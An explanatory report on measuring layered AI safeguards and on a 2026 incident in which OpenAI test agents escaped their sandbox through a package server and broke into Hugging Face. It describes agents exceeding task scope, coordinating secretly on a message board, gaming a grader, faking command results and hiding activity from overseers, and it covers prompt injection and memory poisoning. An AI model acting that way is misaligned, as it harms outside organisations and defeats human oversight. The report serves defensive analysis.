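The objection holds for a rate quoted without specifying the attacker. But a fixed test still shows how a defense performs against people who only copy known jailbreaks, and rates are useful for comparing configurations against the same attacker. Bayoumi and colleagues' layered defense had the lowest attack success rate on both models in both kinds of test, although on Llama 3.1 its lead over the better single defense under repeated attack could have been due to chance.

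For attackers who adapt, Clymer and colleagues propose replacing the single rate with a curve. Red-teamers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer plots how many they get against the time they spend. Account bans would interrupt this work, so the developer doesn't enforce them during the test. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and the developer adds that time to the red-teamers' totals. Experts then estimate how many would-be attackers are willing to spend that long.

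A newly published jailbreak can shift the curve suddenly, so Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers to keep testing after release, including by searching the internet for jailbreaks and buying them on black markets. In a simulation with made-up inputs, the risk took three months to cross the developer's limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, because each attempt at serious harm took a long time. A developer who could respond within a month would have had time to fix the safeguards or restrict access. If an attacker needs only a few answers and a few days, a response within a month would come too late, so the safeguards have to hold on the first day.

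## How can a success or failure be traced to one layer?

A developer who knows how often attacks get past the whole product doesn't know which layer to repair or which layers could be removed. Testers have four common ways to find out. They can log which layer stopped each request, add the layers one at a time, remove one layer from the complete product, or keep a layer in place and replace its decisions. These methods often give different results because each one measures something different.

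### Four ways to divide the same result

In the invented test of 100 harmful requests, the classifier blocked 80 and the model refused 70. For 60 of the requests, either layer would have been enough on its own. Together, the two layers stopped 90.

Logging takes the least work. The tester runs the complete product and records which layer stopped each request. Because the classifier checks requests before the model sees them, the log shows 80 blocks by the classifier and 10 refusals by the model. If the classifier checked the model's answers instead and reached the same verdicts, the log would show 70 refusals and 20 blocks. A log therefore shows which layer stopped a request, but not what would have happened without that layer.

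With addition, the tester starts with a helpful-only model and no classifier, then switches on one layer at a time and repeats the requests after each change. The classifier contributes 80 if the tester adds it first and 20 if it comes last. The model's refusals contribute 70 if added first and 10 if added last. This method suits a developer who already has some layers and wants to know what the next one would add.

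Removal, or ablation, takes one layer out of the complete product to measure what the developer would lose if that layer failed. Removing the classifier reduces the number of requests stopped from 90 to 70, and removing the model's refusals instead reduces it to 80. These losses of 20 and 10 add up to only 30, because either layer can stop the other 60 requests on its own. A developer who concluded from the small losses that neither layer mattered, and removed both, would stop none of the 90 requests.

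Substitution leaves the layer in place but replaces its decisions, either with a constant or with those of another component. If the classifier passes everything, the product stops 70 requests, the same as with removal, because nothing else in this simple product depends on the classifier. If it blocks everything, the product stops all 100, along with every harmless request. Any classifier in this position would therefore leave the total between 70 and 100, so even a perfect one could stop only 10 more requests than the current one.

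| Method | Question it answers | Classifier | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging, classifier first | Which layer stopped each request? | 80 | 10 |
| Addition, classifier first | What does each layer add to the earlier ones? | 80 | 10 |
| Addition, model first | The same, in the other order | 20 | 70 |
| Removal | What would the product lose without this layer? | 20 | 10 |
| Substitution of the classifier | How much can its decisions change? | From 70 to 100 stopped in total | Unchanged |

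### Averaging over the orders

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, is a way to divide credit without choosing an order. For each layer, the tester takes every order in which the layers could be added, measures how many more requests the product stops when that layer arrives, and averages the results:

*a layer's share = average over all orders of (requests stopped with the layer and those before it − requests stopped with only those before it)*

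Two layers have two possible orders, so each layer's share is the average of two numbers. The classifier gets (80 + 20) / 2 = 50, and the model gets (70 + 10) / 2 = 40. The shares sum to 90, the number of requests the product stopped. Each layer gets full credit for the requests it alone can stop and half the credit for the 60 that both can stop.

The calculation requires a result for every combination of layers, so the number of configurations to test doubles with each added layer, from 4 for two layers to 128 for seven. A tester can approximate the average from a sample of the orders. Researchers have also used the Shapley value for other parts of a system. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) divides credit among the attacks that a developer uses to build a defense, and *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) divides responsibility among the steps of an agent's run.

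The even split is a convention, though, and a layer's share can change when the layer does not. Suppose the developer adds an exact copy of the classifier. The copy stops nothing new, so the product still stops 90 requests, but the Shapley shares become 30 for each classifier and 30 for the model. The model's share falls from 40 to 30 even though it refuses the same requests as before.

The classifier has no single true share, because there is no fact about which layer was responsible for the 60 overlapping requests. The right figure depends on the decision. A developer considering removing the classifier needs the 20, while one planning to put it in front of a model that never refuses needs the 80. The 50 divides credit fairly, but it doesn't predict the effect of either choice.

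These figures also depend on the model. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents that operate simulated control rooms, compared results with a set of guardrails on and off. With GPT-5.4 mini as the operator, switching the guardrails on cut attack success by 16.7 percentage points in one setup and 11.1 in another. With Claude Haiku 4.5, attack success rose by 9.8 points. One possible reason is that the guardrails look for structured outputs, such as requests for an action, and the Claude agents more often put harmful content in ordinary prose. Guardrails that lower measured attack success with one model may therefore raise it with another.

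### A guardrail's share of the refusals

Published results for a protected system usually combine the guardrail's blocks with the model's own refusals. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, used logs to separate the two. Their guardrails were classifiers placed in front of the model. When one blocked a request, it returned a fixed message instead of passing the request to the model, so the researchers could count blocks by looking for that exact message. They used another AI model to identify refusals among the remaining answers.

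The main comparison placed WildGuard, a guardrail that reads only text, in front of two small open-weight models that also accept images, InternVL3 and Pixtral. Each condition used 100 harmful requests, and the conditions differed in what the guardrail could read.

| What WildGuard read | Its blocks | Model's refusals | WildGuard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
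| The disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

Only the first two conditions can occur in a real product. In the third, the defender sees the plain request, which a real defender could do only after defeating the disguise. A tester could easily create the third condition by accident, because a widely used benchmark stores the plain and disguised versions side by side. The researchers found no published results from other groups that were inflated by this mistake.

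The share also doesn't measure how much harm the guardrail prevented. Another guardrail, Llama Guard 3, blocked 81 of 100 undisguised text requests in front of both InternVL3 and Pixtral, so its logs looked the same in each case. Attacks on InternVL3 succeeded 5 percent of the time with or without the guardrail, while attack success on Pixtral fell from 45 percent to 9 percent. InternVL3 would have refused almost all of those requests anyway, which evaluators could learn only by testing it without the guardrail.

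A guardrail that does nothing can also seem effective when only the whole system's refusals are counted. InternVL3 systems with two different guardrails refused 100 and 91 of 100 requests sent as images. The first guardrail could read images and produced 99 of the 100 refusals, while the second could read only text and produced none of the 91. With Pixtral, which refuses less, the image-reading guardrail cut attack success from 60 percent to 2 percent, while the two text-only guardrails left it at about 60 percent. A developer who replaced InternVL3 with Pixtral behind a text-only guardrail would have lost most of the protection, even though the guardrail stayed the same.

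Zhang and colleagues designed this analysis after collecting their first data, which makes it easier to find a striking pattern by chance. They then registered their predictions and confirmed them in 20 further conditions. The exact percentages come from small models and one main guardrail, so they probably won't carry over to a current product. The counting method works only for defenses that block a request outright. If a defense rewrites the request and the model then refuses, the log contains a single refusal, although the defense and the model both contributed to it.

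### What happens to the requests when a stage is off?

In a product with several stages, one stage often decides what the next one receives. Removing that stage then changes both where requests go and what is decided about them. In OpenAI's two-stage input classifier, for example, switching off the fast topic check could mean that the slower model reads every message or none. These are very different tests, but a report might describe both as "without the topic check".

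In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) measured how much this matters in BARBICAN, a security gateway their research group built. It sits between an AI agent and its tools and checks for prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker has hidden in material the agent reads. Its early stages decide the clear cases and send borderline inputs to a classifier called the arbitrator. BARBICAN blocks anything still unresolved at the end.

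The researchers ran 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks, through the complete gateway and through altered versions. They counted how many final decisions changed.

| Change to the arbitrator | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Off, with its inputs passed on to later checks | 674 |
| Off, with its inputs left unresolved | 135 |
| Off, with the gateway's own fallback, which treats its inputs as malicious | 12 |
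| On, but always answers "malicious" | 12 |
| On, but always answers "benign" | 140 |
| Replaced by a stronger classifier | 16 |

The first three rows all show the effect of removing the same stage, but the largest figure, 674, is 56 times the smallest. The early stages sent 7,453 inputs to the arbitrator. With the arbitrator off, these inputs continued as if the gateway had allowed them, and a later check caught 6,767 and let 686 through. The complete gateway had let only 12 through, so 674 decisions changed, and 673 of them were attacks that now succeeded.

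The rule that blocks unresolved inputs blocked most of those 673 attacks, though an ordinary ablation table would credit the arbitrator with catching them all. Replacing the arbitrator with each of two constant answers shows that it could release only 152 inputs, because other rules in the gateway limit what it can release. All 152 were attacks, so even a perfect arbitrator could do no better than one that always answers "malicious".

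This also explains why improving the arbitrator didn't help. After the researchers fixed a fault in how it split text into pieces, its ability to tell attacks from harmless inputs rose from 0.39 to 0.86, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the gateway then caught 41 fewer attacks, because the repaired arbitrator labeled more inputs benign and about 97 percent of the inputs it received were attacks. Replacing the arbitrator with a stronger classifier, Prompt Guard 2, changed only 16 decisions. At an earlier stage, where its scores affected what the arbitrator received, the same classifier changed 1,015 decisions, caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms.

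Removal doesn't always mislead this much. The researchers also simulated a chain of publicly available classifiers in which 48 percent of the inputs reaching the arbitrator were attacks. In that chain, removal changed 1,288 or 2,253 decisions, the constant answers changed 721 and 1,288, and the arbitrator clearly outperformed both constants. The methods diverge most when a later stage receives almost nothing but attacks from the earlier ones, or when other rules keep its verdicts from affecting the outcome.

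Most published evaluations would not reveal the problem. Of 19 layered defenses that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined, 16 measured contributions by removing or isolating components, and none substituted a constant answer. Only one fully explained what happened to the inputs of a removed stage. The researchers recommend that testers report three things:

- the share of attacks among a stage's inputs, and how many inputs its "benign" verdict can release
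- what "off" meant in each removal test
- the results with the stage's verdict fixed at "malicious" and at "benign"

Fixing the verdict takes only two more runs. How often the large gap occurs elsewhere is less certain, because BARBICAN is one system and 20,519 of its 25,000 test prompts came from the project's own generator. The tests also classified prompts and did not run agents on real tasks.

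### Failures blamed on the model

Logs can also lead investigators to blame the wrong layer for a failure. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents that write business and medical reports using a shared memory of documents. The memory is part of the harness. They planted a document there that looked like company policy and led the agents to include private details, such as customer numbers, that the rules prohibited.

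The researchers prepared 70 such documents and ran the system with and without each one. If the private details appeared more often with the document present, they knew the memory was the cause. They then took 64 cases with confirmed harm and applied three published methods for identifying the cause of a failure from its log. The first attributed 32 cases to the memory and 32 to the model. The second attributed all 64 to the model. The third classified all 64 as ambiguous.

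The paper's summary emphasizes the second method, which had the most extreme result of the three. None of the methods was reliable, and in ordinary agent failures they find the cause only about 54 percent of the time. A developer who trusted the second method would retrain the model but leave the document in memory, so the failure would return.

Investigators can usually use more than the model's behavior to tell whether a planted document or bad training caused a failure. Ahad and colleagues argue that behavior alone could not separate the two causes, because a badly trained model could produce the same log. But in 59 of 65 cases, the agent's written reasoning cited the planted document as its authority. The investigators had difficulty because the document looked legitimate and the memory had no record of who had added it. Recording where each document came from would have made the right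 explanation much easier to find.

The researchers got better results by reproducing the failure, then removing one document at a time and running the system again after each removal. They started with the documents the agents retrieved most often. If the failure disappeared, the last document removed was the likely cause. This method identified the planted document in 21 of 24 attack scenarios where the failure could be reproduced. In the other three, the agents kept adding patient details even after the document was removed, apparently because of medical vocabulary that had built up in the memory.

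The method raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios, but a sample that small can't rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 20 percent. The 25 attack scenarios, one of which didn't reproduce, came from only eight planted documents. Testing one document at a time could also miss a failure that several documents cause together, or one that any of several documents could cause alone. The second case is the same kind of overlap that makes removal understate each layer's contribution in the 100-request example.

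### Replaying a missing safeguard

Counterfactual replay is a quick way to start investigating whether a missing layer would have prevented an incident in a reduced-safeguard test. Investigators run the missing safeguard on the records of the incident and note whether and when it reacts. OpenAI used this method after its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, and reported that several of its missing safeguards would have flagged the activity.

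A replay is useful only up to the safeguard's first reaction. Suppose a monitor flags 30 of the 40 actions in an agent's log, starting with the fifth. If the monitor had blocked the fifth action, the agent would have received an error message, and its next 35 actions might have been different. It might have given up or found a route the monitor doesn't recognize. The replay suggests that the monitor would have reacted at the fifth action, but it doesn't show that the monitor would have stopped the attack, and the other 29 flags add little evidence.

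If the safeguard only raises alerts, somebody also has to act on them. In June 2026, two weeks before the break-in, a real alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity in the same kind of test, but they advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Even a correct response can come too late. If a replay shows an alert 45 minutes before the damage, and staff may need an hour to stop the run, the alert might not have prevented any of the damage.

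Investigators running a replay also know what they are looking for, so they may choose a monitor or threshold that suits the incident. They should run the same monitor on ordinary records to see how often it raises false alarms, because staff might have dismissed the real alert if there had been many false ones.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) provides some evidence that explaining a failure is easier than preventing it. Canale and Soulis gave 13 AI models the records of 62 failed runs in a simulated online shop and asked each model to correct one action. In a second test, five models watched runs as they happened and could replace one action before it took effect, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at finding mistakes afterward but the worst of the five as a live supervisor. A safeguard may similarly perform worse live than its results on old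 records suggest.

Their scoring method addresses the main weakness of a replay on old records by rerunning the agent, which captures how the agent responds to the change. Some researchers call this procedure counterfactual replay too. They restored the shop to its state just before the chosen step, made the corrected action, and let the original agent continue five times. Since an agent that gets a second try may succeed by luck, they did the same with the agent's original action as a placebo and subtracted its success rate. The best diagnosing model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo.

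A restored run can depart from the original if the saved state omits the position in the sequence of random numbers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed script instead of an AI model, so every continuation should have been identical. The restored copies departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5 percent, and in 20 when it was 20 percent. The saved states had omitted the random number position, and restoring it removed every difference.

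The copies had matched one another in all 24 states, so testers who compared only copies would have missed the fault. The final score never changed either, so this fault might not have altered anyone's conclusions. Still, testers can easily check for it by restoring a run, changing nothing, and seeing whether it continues as the original did. With a commercial model whose answers vary between calls, they would have to compare success rates over many continuations.

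### The smallest experiment for an agent test

Suppose an agent leaves its sandbox during a test and reaches a machine that was off limits. The model tried to leave, the harness may have lacked an instruction to stay or restrictions on the model's tools, and the containment failed to block it. An experiment with four groups of runs can separate these failures.

The tester first builds a sealed copy of the test. It has the same inner boundary, including the weakness that the agent used, and a decoy machine just outside it. A second, independent barrier surrounds everything, and there are no real passwords or connections inside. The first group of runs repeats the original configuration. Each of the other groups changes one component:

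- the model, by using the safety-trained version from the product
- the harness, by using the product's system prompt and tool permissions
- the containment, by repairing the known weakness

The tester keeps the tasks and time limits the same and interleaves runs from the different groups, so that an unrelated change during the experiment affects them all. For each run, the tester records whether the agent tried to cross the boundary and whether it reached the decoy. A tool call that the harness denies counts as an attempt, because otherwise the harness would seem to have changed the model's behavior when it had only blocked an action.

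With 50 runs per group, the invented results might be as follows:

| Configuration | Runs with an attempt | Runs that reached the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 10 |
| Different model | 4 | 2 |
| Different harness | 5 | 3 |
| Repaired containment | 21 | 0 |

The containment failed, since half of the runs with an attempt in the original configuration reached the decoy. Repairing it stopped the escapes but left the model just as likely to try. The repair is valuable, but a new weakness would let attempts succeed again. Changing either the model or the harness prevented about three-quarters of the attempts. A report that attributed the attempts only to the model would leave out an easier way to prevent most of them, which is to change the harness.

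Four groups are enough because the tester records attempts separately from escapes. With escapes alone, all three changes would look like similar successes, and the tester couldn't tell a model that had stopped trying from a boundary that had held. The numbers are still small. The difference between 20 attempts and 5 is unlikely to be chance, but the difference between 5 and 4 is too small to mean anything. The repaired boundary held in all 21 runs with an attempt, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 13 percent.

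Four groups can't show how the changes work together. The safer model and the stricter harness might prevent the same attempts or different ones, and a fifth group with both changes would help settle which. Testing every combination of the three components takes eight groups, and the tester would need all eight to calculate Shapley values.

If the original escape was rare, 50 fresh runs will probably contain no attempts. The tester can then restore the incident to a point shortly before the first attempt and continue from there in all four configurations, with the original one as the placebo. This needs far fewer runs, but the replacement model starts with a history that another model wrote. It might refuse the next step even though it would have reached the boundary by another route in a fresh run, or it might never have reached the restored point on its own.

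## Which layers failed when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Several of the safeguards in OpenAI's products did not fail, because OpenAI had switched them off for the test. The layers that did fail were the models' training to stay within limits, the network isolation and the human response.

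### What OpenAI was testing

The agents were working on the 898 tasks of the ExploitGym benchmark. In each task, an agent must retrieve a flag by exploiting a specific flaw in a program. OpenAI uses the results to judge how well a model can hack and which safeguards it needs. It runs the test without the cyber classifiers that its products use.

The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model was about as large as Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that the research model ran about 95 percent of the agents in the attack and Sol about 5 percent. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, and OpenAI let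 them investigate on its premises.

As far as the investigators could tell, neither model was helpful-only. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described both as having "reduced cyber refusals". For Sol, this may mean only that the classifiers were off. It is less clear whether OpenAI had also trained the research model to refuse less.

The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access. OpenAI let them install software through an internal server that fetched packages from outside and stored copies, and they used this server to escape.

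| Layer | State during the test | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and training to stay within limits | On, with fewer cyber refusals | Most agents that discussed limits went past them |
| Classifiers | Off | Nothing blocked dangerous requests or answers |
| System prompt and harness | Simple research version | The agents lacked the product's instructions to stay within bounds |
| Action review | Off | No second model checked risky actions before they ran |
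| Reasoning monitor | Not running on these tests | Nobody received alerts about the agents' written plans |
| Network isolation | On | Agents got around it through the package server |
| Credential limits | Weak, because many runs shared one credential | Agents used it to communicate and to gain more control |
| Human response | On | Staff let one run continue, then later repaired the server and resumed testing |

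### From the first messages to the disclosure

OpenAI published a technical report on August 26 that traces the agents' behavior back to the spring, when similar problems appeared in training:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 8–12 | Agents in training cannot get files they need and start misusing the package server. One leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file. |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the server. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices the messages and some of the forbidden internet access. |
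| June 26 | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator control of the server. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff let the run continue. |
| July 4–7 | The agents' activity crashes the server. OpenAI discovers that they had taken it over, rebuilds it and resumes cyber tests. |
| July 8–9 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| July 10 | An agent finds the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users exposed online and shares them. |
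| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems until it shuts them out. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and connect its agents to the attack. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part. |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets but no sign of tampering with the public models or datasets.

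Hugging Face discovered the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. OpenAI's alert on July 19 came six days after the attack had ended and concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, where they read 956 stored secrets. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face already had. This was how OpenAI found out that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

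### Models that knew they were out of scope

Refusal training mainly protects against harmful requests, and nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Preventing the attack depended on the models staying within the limits of an assignment that already involved hacking. Their instructions were to use only the intended flaw, and agents often wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task. One of them continued anyway, explaining, "However task impossible, peers doing it."

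The training did have some effect, though it usually didn't stop the models from breaking into a company's servers. One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another considered emailing a dataset's owner from a compromised account to ask for access, but first asked the other agents for consent. The agent that vetoed the email as social engineering was the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials.

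No agent told a human what was happening. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered doing so.

### One server behind several barriers

The network isolation worked where OpenAI had expected an attack. On July 9, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly, and OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it. The agent then got out through a previously unknown flaw in the package server.

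Like the flag on Anthropic's contractor platforms, that server was a shared cause of failure for several barriers. It could contact the outside world, which the sandboxes could not. It also served many agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, and they could see traces of each other's activity on it. By misusing the server, the agents escaped both kinds of isolation.

Shared credentials made this worse. By design, many research runs used the same credential for the package server. In May, agents used it to leave messages for each other without exploiting any flaw. In June, they used it as a starting point to gain administrator control. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs on July 5 and 6, but agents could still leave messages with the permissions they needed to install software, and a new message board appeared on July 8.

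Hugging Face's barriers also failed. The way it processed uploaded datasets let the agents run commands on production machines, where they found credentials that gave them access to other systems.

### June 27: a correct alert and a run that continued

On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. They also found that the agents were using the package server to pass messages to each other and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

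Detection and much of the diagnosis had worked, but the staff missed that agents had gained administrator control of the server the day before. OpenAI discovered this only on July 5, after the server had crashed.

OpenAI gives no reason for the staff's advice. One plausible explanation is that signs of hacking are normal in a hacking test, so an alert that would cause alarm elsewhere looked routine. But the location of the activity should have mattered more than its type. The tasks called for attacks on assigned programs, and a message board between isolated agents was not part of any task.

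The warning also failed to reach the leaders responsible for incident response. On July 5 and 6, they did not know about the message board or understand why the communication mattered, although on-call staff had found the board about a week earlier and another team had seen a message board in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

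Stopping the run on June 27 might not have prevented the break-in. The agents that attacked Hugging Face started on or after July 7, used a rebuilt server and got out through a different flaw. But stopping it then would probably have exposed the server takeover a week sooner and given OpenAI more time to ask why its agents kept trying to get out.

OpenAI responded much more strongly to the July 5 alert, but it repaired only the containment, not the agents' tendency to leave it. The company took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had used and reported it to the software's maker. Cyber tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet within minutes of midnight UTC on July 8.

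### Tasks that nobody could solve

The agents' attempts to leave were heavily concentrated on tasks that no model had ever answered correctly in OpenAI's tests, despite many tries. These made up 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Relative to the size of each group, the unsolved tasks came up about 47 times as often as the rest.

Some of these tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym estimates that an agent cannot exploit 30 to 40 percent of the target programs through the intended flaw. If the same share of tasks is impossible, that would be at least 269 tasks, about 70 more than the number no model has solved. Either the estimate is too high, or models have received credit for impossible tasks by another route.

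The second possibility is realistic. Within hours of setting up the new message board in July, agents found a general way to produce any task's flag without exploiting the target. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check how an agent had obtained a flag, so submitting a flag produced this way would have earned full marks. A score from a run that used this method could therefore overstate the ability OpenAI was trying to measure.

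The agents didn't know this. Many had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had got by cheating. They spent days looking for ways to fool this imaginary grader, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for the same reason. Of 100 sampled agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment, 97 showed interest in the scoring program or information about it. An AI classifier labeled this as the main motive for about 60 of them, and the search for solutions or other agents' transcripts as the main motive for about 30. OpenAI's first statement, written before most of this analysis, described the attack as a search for test solutions.

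Agents were also more likely to probe their sandbox and join the message board the longer they could work. OpenAI had given some of them far larger reasoning budgets than its products allow, to measure the models' best performance. Good elicitation includes a generous budget, so this risk is a problem for anyone running a capability test. The effect of budget is hard to separate from the effect of task difficulty, since agents presumably spend longest on the tasks they can't solve. Repeating the test with the same budgets but without the 198 unsolved tasks would show how much difference the budget makes on its own.

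### Cheating that earned a reward

Agents had received rewards for similar behavior in training. In one exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and received a reward. In another, the agent had to make a post on a test website show a particular time, but the website gave it no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and also received a reward.

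OpenAI searched past training runs for similar cases. In the runs that led to the research model, cheating became more common as training progressed. Out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure also became more common in one of those runs. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. The research model had also been in training while the earlier message board and the unintended internet access existed.

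This is good evidence that training rewarded the kind of behavior seen in July, but it doesn't show how much of the break-in the rewards caused. OpenAI looked for these patterns after the incident and knew what it wanted to find. A stronger test would be to train a similar model without rewarding the cheating and give it the same tasks.

### How a few escapes became an attack by 700 agents

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board between July 8 and July 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Among the 533 agents that were active during the attack and had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90 percent took part.

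The agents divided up the work and shared what they learned. One coordinator handed out hundreds of assignments. Agents with little time left volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, because the results could help the others. When an agent found working Hugging Face credentials, it posted them immediately, so agents that arrived later didn't have to find their own.

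Tests of one agent at a time can therefore badly understate the danger. Suppose an agent working alone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. A test of 100 isolated agents would almost certainly show no escapes, but with 20,000 agents, there is about an 86 percent chance that at least one will find a way out. If the agents can communicate, that one success may let all of them escape.

### Would the missing safeguards have prevented the break-in?

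After the incident, OpenAI tested the layers that had been off. The results are encouraging, but OpenAI calls some of them preliminary and gives few details.

To measure the effect of the system prompt and harness, OpenAI built a new test of how often a model compromises out-of-scope infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. With a production harness and system prompt, the rate could fall to less than 1 percent of the rate with the simpler prompts used in research. OpenAI's report attributes a drop of this size to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the harness of Codex, the company's coding agent, in another. These may be separate tests, or one passage may name the wrong product. The difference matters because the two products give a model different tools and instructions.

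In the example of 20,000 agents, a hundredfold drop would cut the chance of at least one escape from 86 percent to about 2 percent. But OpenAI reports neither the original rate nor the number of runs. If the original rate was 10 percent, showing that the new one is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 runs without a compromise, by the 3/*n* rule. OpenAI also doesn't name the model it tested. It stopped all use of the research model on July 25, so any later runs must have used another one. It also doesn't state whether the agents in the new test could communicate, although communication had a large influence in July.

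OpenAI also ran action review on records from the incident. In Codex, this layer has a second model check any action that needs extra permissions before it runs, then block it or ask the user. OpenAI found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. A replay doesn't show what the agents would have done after a block. An unattended test also has no user to ask, so the reviewer would have to block actions by itself. In a hacking test, many of the actions it blocked might be legitimate parts of the task, and OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate.

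The agents' tampering is also a problem for any layer that relies on records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those they examined, in which agents had faked the result of a command. In the most advanced version, an agent could appear to run one command while running another. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI means that nobody changed the logs after they were recorded, since the faked results were already false when the system recorded them. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the setup steps remained visible. A more careful version could mislead a reviewer that trusted the recorded command.

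OpenAI's most specific claim is that the reasoning monitoring it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Under the company's current targets, an alert and a decision should together take an hour, so the team would have had plenty of time. The agents were also easy to monitor this way because they wrote openly about cheating, and a search of the transcripts found no evidence that they had tried to disguise their reasoning to fool the grader.

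Still, OpenAI expanded this system after the incident, when it knew what such an attack looked like. The lead time also doesn't show that the page would have come before the agents left the test environment, since they reached the internet about three days before the breach. The run had also continued after the alert on June 27, two weeks before the breach.

The classifier result is the least informative. OpenAI found that its production classifiers would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe. Those flags would be correct, since ExploitGym asks for working attacks. Turning the classifiers on would have prevented the break-in by blocking the test itself. The result doesn't show that a classifier could allow an assigned attack on a test program while blocking an unauthorized attack on a real company.

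The classifiers were off for the agents carrying out the attack, but they hindered the investigation. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the intrusion with commercial AI models, the safeguards blocked their requests because these contained real attack commands. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines.

The harness and system prompt result is the best evidence of the four that a missing layer would have changed the agents' behavior, because OpenAI measured what models did with that layer in place. The results for action review and reasoning monitoring make it likely that those layers would have detected the attack. None of the four results shows that a single layer would have been enough, or how well the layers would have worked together.

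They do cast doubt on the decision to switch off so much at once. OpenAI said it left the deployment safeguards off because the test was meant to measure cyber ability. That is a good reason to remove classifiers, which would block the assigned tasks, but a weaker one to go without a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff, because such a monitor wouldn't lower the score. The case for removing the system prompt is somewhere in between. An instruction to stay within bounds might make a model too cautious on legitimate tasks, but OpenAI could measure that effect by running some of the solvable tasks with and without the instruction.

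### How much could outsiders check?

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research is the main check on OpenAI's account. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

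They had no access to the research model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI told them its own researchers had none either. They therefore couldn't rerun the test with one layer restored to see whether the model still tried to leave. The agreed scope also excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's systems and the company's response.

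The amount of material also limited the investigation. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. One summary didn't make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it gave a malicious code change a harmless description. The investigators saw no sign that Sol was lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

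Their findings also changed as OpenAI gave them more data. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which covered only about 30 percent of the agents' activity related to the attack. On the third visit, they had a larger set that covered a little over 90 percent of the activity on the main board, and only then learned that agents had successfully faked some command results.

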